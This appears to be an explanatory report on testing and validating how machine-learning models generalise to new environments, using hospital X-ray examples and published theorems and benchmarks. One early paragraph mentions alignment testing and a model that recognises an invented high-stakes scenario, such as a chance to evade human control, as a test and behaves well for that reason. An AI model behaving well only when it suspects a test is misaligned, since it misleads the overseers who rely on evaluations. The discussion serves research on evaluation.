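Every hospital held out for testing is unavailable for training. A developer with 20 hospitals who holds out four can train on 16, but even if the model passes at all four, the upper bound on its failure rate is 53 per cent. Holding out ten lowers the bound to 26 per cent if the model passes at all of them, but the model then has only ten training hospitals and may be worse. The developer can retrain on all 20 after the test, but the bound applies to the earlier model, not the retrained one.

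Holding out environments for testing limits training much less when environments are easy to obtain. Zeng and colleagues could hold out 50 of their 400 puzzle environments and still train on hundreds. A developer who needs hospitals may not be able to recruit even 59 in total, the number that testing alone requires for a 5 per cent bound.

A similar trade-off is debated in alignment training, which aims to make an AI system behave as its developers intend. The situations that matter most, such as an opportunity to evade human control, are useful for both training and testing. The argument for training on them is that developers should not rely on generalisation from harmless cases to the most dangerous ones. The argument for holding them out is that good behaviour in a situation used for training may not extend to others. Kutasov and colleagues' results from training on close copies of their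 tests support this concern.

A model may also recognise an invented high-stakes scenario as a test and behave well for that reason. Its behaviour would then be weak evidence of what it would do in a real situation, even if the scenario had been held out of training. Developers could leave one kind of dangerous situation out of training at a time, as with hospitals, but a final model trained on every kind could not be tested on an unfamiliar one.

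## Why a diversity diagnostic is hard to validate

Held-out tests and diversity diagnostics both rely on environments the developer already has. On their own, they cannot show whether a model will work in a new environment, and neither can any number computed from the training data.

### The same reading for two hospitals

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The developer calculates the diagnostic from the training environments alone, so the same training data always give the same reading.
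2. The same training data also give the same model, apart from chance variation between training runs.
3. Two possible target environments are compatible with these training data, and the model works in one and fails in the other.
4. The reading is therefore the same whether the model is going to work or fail.

Suppose a classifier trained by ERM on hospitals A and B learns to rely on the mark. It is right 10 per cent of the time at hospital C, but 85 per cent of the time at hospital F, which reserves its portable scanner for the sickest patients, as A and B do. The mark's correlation with the diagnosis is 0.8 at A and 0.6 at B, so the range across the training hospitals is 0.2 wherever the classifier is deployed. Treating 0.2 as diverse enough would be wrong for C, and treating it as too low would be wrong for F.

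The argument therefore applies even to a shortcut that varies in training. It also applies to a model that ignores the mark. At a hospital for chronic lung disease, nearly every patient might show signs in the lungs, with or without pneumonia, so the lung rule would be right only about half the time.

The first two premises are hard to dispute, so a reply has to restrict which targets are possible.

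### The impossibility theorems

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, proved that the problem remains even if the developer also has unlabelled inputs from the target. They consider three assumptions about a training environment and a target:

- **Similar inputs:** the candidate rules can hardly tell the two sets of inputs apart.
- **A shared rule:** some candidate rule has a low error in both environments.
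- **Covariate shift:** the same input has the same correct answer in both environments, although some inputs may be more common in one.

Similar inputs and a shared rule are together enough for successful learning, even by ERM. Covariate shift cannot replace either of them.

To retell their proof with thermometers, suppose the one at the training hospital shows only odd tenths of a degree, the one at the target hospital shows only even tenths, and every candidate rule is a temperature cut-off. The readings are spread almost identically, so the inputs are similar. Covariate shift also holds, but only because no reading occurs at both hospitals. If every patient at the training hospital is healthy, the patients at the target hospital could all be healthy or all be sick, and the developer's data would be the same either way. Any classifier's error rates in these two cases add up to 100 per cent,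 so it is wrong at least half the time in one of them.

Like these readings, X-ray images almost never repeat exactly, so the assumption that identical images have identical diagnoses rules out very little. Ben-David and Urner (2012), in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation and the Utility of Unlabeled Target Samples*, found that even under much stronger assumptions, the amount of data required can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows.

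Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, gives a simpler version of the argument, in which a region of inputs occurs only in the target. If the training hospitals treat only adults and the target hospital also treats children, two opposite ways of labelling the children's X-rays fit the training data equally well.

The same limit applies to choosing a training method. Ben-David and colleagues construct two problems with identical data, including the unlabelled target inputs. Giving more weight to training examples that resemble the target cuts the target error from 100 per cent to zero in one problem and raises it from zero to 100 per cent in the other.

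These theorems are about learning a good classifier. A diagnostic only has to predict an existing classifier's accuracy, but Garg and colleagues, who proposed average thresholded confidence, prove that this is no easier in general. Even if we know the training distribution and the distribution of the target's inputs exactly, we can identify an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the target only if our assumptions also determine the target's correct answers.

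Suppose a lung sign appears in 90 per cent of sick patients and 40 per cent of healthy ones, and half the patients are sick. Diagnosing by the sign alone is then 75 per cent accurate. At a new hospital, the sign appears in 80 per cent of the unlabelled images. If patients with and without the sign are each as likely to be sick as before, accuracy there is 73 per cent. If instead the disease is more common, but the sign is as frequent among sick and healthy patients as before, accuracy is 84 per cent. The images alone cannot show which is true.

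### Assuming that the target comes from the same population

One reply is to assume that the target and training environments come from the same population, as in the population promise. *Robust Representation Learning through Explicit Environment Modeling* aims for good average performance under this assumption, even when the environment directly affects the correct answer, for example when hospitals define pneumonia differently.

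Hospital C can still exist under this assumption but may be rare. If the mark is reliable at 95 per cent of hospitals, a developer who approves the mark classifier will be right for 95 per cent of them, with or without calculating a diagnostic. To be useful, a diagnostic has to do better than this base rate and also compete with a direct test on hospitals drawn from the same population.

The developer can check part of this assumption. Suppose a model is tested at ten hospitals in the order they joined a study, and the last three have the three lowest scores. If the order had nothing to do with the scores, the chance of this would be 1 in 120, so it would be evidence that the population is changing. Scores with no trend would suggest that the population has been stable so far, but they would not show that the next buyer belongs to it.

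### Limiting how far the target may shift

A developer can instead assume a limit on how different the target may be. Zhao sets out a well-known bound of this kind, from earlier work by Ben-David and others:

target error ≤ training error + ½d + λ.

Here d is twice the largest difference between the environments in how often any pair of candidate rules disagrees. The term λ is the lowest sum of training error and target error that any single candidate rule achieves.

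Take the four rules from the earlier example: go by the lungs, go by the mark, go against the mark, and call everyone healthy. In the pooled data from A and B, the lungs and the mark disagree in 32.5 per cent of patients. At C they disagree in 70 per cent, so ½d is 37.5 points. The lung rule has the lowest total error, at 25 + 25 = 50 points. For the mark rule, the bound is

15 + 37.5 + 50 = 102.5 per cent.

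This is correct, since the true error is 90 per cent, but useless, since no error can exceed 100 per cent.

The developer can measure the training error and could estimate d from unlabelled images at C, but calculating λ requires diagnoses from C. Without λ, the developer would get a figure of 52.5 per cent, far below the true error. Zhao also describes testable learning, a recent approach in which the method examines unlabelled target data and may return no classifier. This lets the developer test an assumption about the inputs, but only once the target is known.

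A limit can also apply to a particular feature. Radiologists might be confident that the mark will be right at least 70 per cent of the time at any hospital, which would limit the mark rule's error to 30 per cent. A training hospital where the mark is right only 60 per cent of the time would refute this limit, but data from training hospitals cannot prove that it holds for the target, however many there are.

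### Using causal knowledge

*Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim, 2025) shows how to calculate how badly a given classifier could do in any target that fits the developer's causal assumptions. The developer draws a diagram of which variables affect which others and marks the relations that may differ between the training environments and the target. An algorithm then searches all the targets consistent with the diagram and the training data for the one where the classifier's error is highest.

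In the X-ray example, the disease affects the lungs directly and affects the mark through the staff's choice of scanner. Suppose only that choice can change between training and the target. The lung rule then has 25 per cent error in every such target, while the mark rule's error could reach 100 per cent. A developer who knows this can tell a safe classifier from an unsafe one, although the training data are the same for both.

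Jalaldoust and colleagues tested their method on coloured digits with the same proportions as hospitals A and B. They estimated a worst-case error of about 95 per cent for a model trained by ERM, 65 per cent for IRM and 25 per cent for a model trained on greyscale images. They also used the search to train a classifier. In each round, they generated data from the current classifier's worst target and retrained the classifier to handle all the targets found so far. After the association between colour and label had reversed from one round to the next, the classifier ignored colour, and its worst-case error was about 25 per cent. They acknowledge that comparing this result with IRM's is unfair, because IRM does not receive the diagram.

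The bound can also be informative when some uncertainty remains. In a small artificial problem, a classifier had errors of about 11 and 6 per cent in the two training environments, and its worst-case error was 18 per cent. More data from these environments would not remove this uncertainty, because different targets would be consistent with the environments even if we knew them perfectly.

The training data can contradict parts of the diagram. If the developer assumes that lung signs have the same relation to disease at A, B and the target, a difference between A and B would disprove the assumption, but agreement between them would not prove that the relation holds at the target. The developer also has to know that the mark exists to include it in the diagram. Jalaldoust and colleagues accept that this restricts the method to a narrow class of problems, since causal diagrams are hard to draw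 for images and text.

### Why the samples are so small

A diagnostic that is wrong about some possible targets might still be right about most real ones. To find out, researchers would have to compare its readings with performance in new environments, which takes far more data than they might expect.

Each set of training environments gives one diversity estimate and one generalisation result to compare it with. Training a thousand networks on the same three hospitals, or testing them on 100,000 more X-rays, would make the result more precise but would not add a second comparison. Ng and colleagues could use more than 3,000 models because their measure describes a single model, whereas Zhou and colleagues had six settings for an estimate that describes a whole set of environments.

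A correlation r across n sets is statistically significant at the 5 per cent level if it exceeds

t/√(t² + n − 2),

where t comes from a standard table and is 2.78 for six sets. The last column below gives the approximate chance that a study would detect a true correlation of 0.5.

| Sets of environments | Smallest significant correlation | Chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
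| 6 | 0.81 | 16% |
| 10 | 0.63 | 31% |
| 20 | 0.44 | 62% |
| 50 | 0.28 | 96% |

With six sets, a study would usually miss a useful diagnostic. Any significant correlation it did find would be at least 0.81, which would exaggerate a true correlation of 0.5. The table also assumes the sets are independent, but Zhou's settings formed three pairs, one per dataset. Even a worthless diagnostic would have a one-in-eight chance of ranking the two settings correctly in all three pairs.

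Reusing hospitals does not solve the problem. A researcher with eight training hospitals can form 70 different sets of four, but each set overlaps with all but one of the others. One unusual hospital would affect the results from half of the sets.

### Benchmarks where ordinary accuracy predicts the result

On many benchmarks, the models that do best on new data from the training environments also do best in the target environment. Researchers call this pattern accuracy on the line. It makes a diversity diagnostic too easy to validate, because any measure that correlates with in-distribution accuracy will also appear to predict OOD accuracy.

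Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that most leading benchmarks show a strong positive correlation between in-distribution and OOD accuracy because they lack the kind of shift that makes a shortcut fail. They derive conditions under which a target would reveal that a model relies on a spurious feature, and show that the accuracy correlation should not be strongly positive when these conditions hold. A related paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, concludes that a target can reveal this reliance only if the spurious correlation reverses or becomes weak enough there.

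The choice of target can even reverse the verdict on a diagnostic. Suppose one set of hospitals has a high reading and leads a model to use the lungs, while another has a low reading and leads a model to use the mark. Their accuracies are as follows:

| Training set | Rule learned | Accuracy at hospital F | Accuracy at hospital C |
|---|---|---|---|
| High reading | Go by the lungs | 75% | 75% |
| Low reading | Go by the mark | 85% | 10% |

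A researcher who tested only at F would conclude that a high reading predicts worse performance, while one who tested only at C would think the diagnostic works very well.

Accuracy on the line might instead mean that harmful shortcuts are rare in practice and the benchmarks are realistic. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) give a reason to doubt this in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*. They searched the target data in widely used benchmarks for groups of examples that break the pattern, and in some cases found that models with higher ordinary accuracy did worse on more than half of the target examples. Such a search will always find a few exceptions by chance, but groups this large that also share a recognisable theme are harder to dismiss.

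Researchers can create a suitable target by planting a shortcut and reversing it. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) did this with clinical data. When the planted correlation was extreme, ERM relied on it completely and did worse than chance in the environment where it was reversed. A reference model with access to that environment's data scored exceptionally well there, but only by relying on the reversed correlation. A high score on one target therefore doesn't prove that a model has found an invariant feature, so validation needs several targets.

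### Targets already seen in pretraining

Most image models start from a network pretrained on ImageNet. If the target resembles ImageNet, the model may do well on it whatever the developer's own training environments contain.

In *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) looked for this by training either the whole network or only its last layer. Training only the last layer forced the network to rely mostly on what it had learned from ImageNet. The table shows the results on PACS, with each style held out in turn. The distance between the held-out images and ImageNet is calculated from the average and spread of a network's internal features.

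| Held-out style | Distance from ImageNet | Accuracy, last layer trained | Accuracy, whole network trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 104 | 97.7% | 97.4% |
| Paintings | 128 | 71.8% | 86.1% |
| Cartoons | 149 | 53.8% | 80.4% |
| Sketches | 210 | 45.9% | 77.1% |

Training the whole network on paintings, cartoons and sketches, rather than only the last layer, brought no benefit on photographs. When the test images were sketches, training the whole network added 31 points. On another dataset, OfficeHome, training only the last layer gave the better average, at 67.9 per cent against 65.5.

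Yu and colleagues conclude that information about the test data had leaked through pretraining. The evidence is not conclusive, because training the whole network can also damage useful general features. With a network pretrained on unlabelled images, training the whole network was again better, by 57.3 to 43.4 per cent on OfficeHome. This could mean that less information had leaked, or just that the features were less ready for use.

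Either way, accuracy on the photographs is poor evidence about the three training styles. Holding out one style at a time can also create a false correlation, because each training set is tested on a different target. The target is easiest for the set without photographs and hardest for the set without sketches. A diagnostic that gave high readings to sets containing sketches would therefore appear to predict accuracy, even if it measured nothing useful. Testing every training set on the same targets avoids this.

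### Environments chosen for a high reading

A diagnostic may work on randomly chosen environments but fail once developers start choosing environments to raise its score. This is Goodhart's law: a measure often becomes less reliable when people make it a target. In Zhao's example from language models, a model trained to predict people's preferences may reward length because people often prefer detailed answers. Further training on those rewards can then make answers longer but less useful.

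A developer could raise the range of correlations by choosing hospitals with few images, different disease rates or different standards for diagnosing pneumonia, none of which would expose the mark. Choosing among many hospitals also inflates the range by chance. Suppose 100 hospitals are identical, each supplies 100 images, and a feature has no relation to the diagnosis at any of them. The highest and lowest measured correlations would still differ by about 0.5 on average. A developer who picked those two hospitals would get a high reading for that feature even though the hospitals were identical. Measuring the correlations again on 100 new images from each would reveal the mistake, because the difference would fall to about 0.11 on average.

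Training methods that match a network's internal features across environments, such as CORAL, have a similar problem. Galstyan (2022), in *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms*, found that many methods matched features in the training environments but not in unseen ones. Matching in unseen environments was associated with lower error there, but success at the training objective did not guarantee it.

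A validation that uses only randomly chosen environments therefore cannot show that a diagnostic is safe to use for choosing them.

### What a sound validation would involve

A study that avoided these problems would have the following steps:

1. Before training any models, the researchers publish the exact diagnostic, the features it uses and the results they predict.
2. They form many sets of environments, each with the same number of environments and examples. They choose some sets at random and others for their high readings.
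3. They train the same kind of model on each set several times and average the results, so that each set counts once.
4. They test every model on the same new targets, which played no part in designing the diagnostic and do not resemble the pretraining data.
5. They check whether the diagnostic predicts the results better than held-out accuracy does.

The 208 American hospitals in the eICU database would be enough for a study of moderate size. Researchers could reserve 40 as targets and divide the other 168 into 28 separate sets of six, which would give them a nearly 80 per cent chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5. Any sets chosen for high readings would have to come from the same 168 hospitals, leaving fewer for the random sets.

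The diagnostic needs to be compared with held-out accuracy because the two may contain the same information. Suppose target accuracy has a correlation of 0.6 with the diagnostic and 0.7 with held-out accuracy, and these two predictors have a correlation of 0.8 with each other. Held-out accuracy alone would explain 49 per cent of the variation in target accuracy. Adding the diagnostic would raise this only to 49.4 per cent, even though the diagnostic alone would explain 36 per cent.

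The researchers should also record how well each known shortcut predicts the answer in the pooled data. If the sets with high readings also have weaker shortcuts, ERM will improve because the shortcuts are weaker, as in Zheng and Teng's experiments. Training a second model with a method that compares environments, such as IRM, would show whether the differences between environments help in their own right.

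The targets need to include some where shortcuts fail. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* recommends looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, which can change the relation between a feature and the answer without researchers doing anything. Using several targets also makes it harder to tune a method to the test. Yu and colleagues measured how much accuracy rose when they chose a model's settings with test data instead of data from the training environments. When they had to choose one set of settings for three targets instead of one, this unfair gain fell by 35 to 79 per cent in four comparisons.

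Even a successful validation would apply only to the kinds of shift it included. Garg and colleagues examined methods that use labelled data from some target distributions to learn how a statistic relates to accuracy, then use that relation to predict accuracy on others. They found that the relation can vary substantially with the kind of shift, and demonstrated a failure on real data. A diagnostic that works across American hospitals in one decade might therefore fail when a new type of scanner arrives.

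Computer-generated environments make such a study much cheaper. *Leveraging weights signals* (2025) comes close to the design, although it predicts generalisation from an agent's weights instead of the diversity of its training levels. Each CoinRun agent trained on 20 levels and then played 500 new ones. In a second game, each agent trained on a single level and then played 1,000 new ones. The researchers chose one level because agents trained on more would have had similar scores, leaving less variation to predict. Using one level therefore makes a correlation easier to find than it would be among well-trained agents. The test levels also came from the same generator as the training levels, as in the earlier CoinRun experiments.

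Goddard and colleagues' regression experiments provide another part of the design, since the researchers controlled both the number and the spread of the training tasks. They did not try to estimate the spread from the tasks, but another researcher could compute a diagnostic from the same task pools and check it against the true spread and the models' performance.
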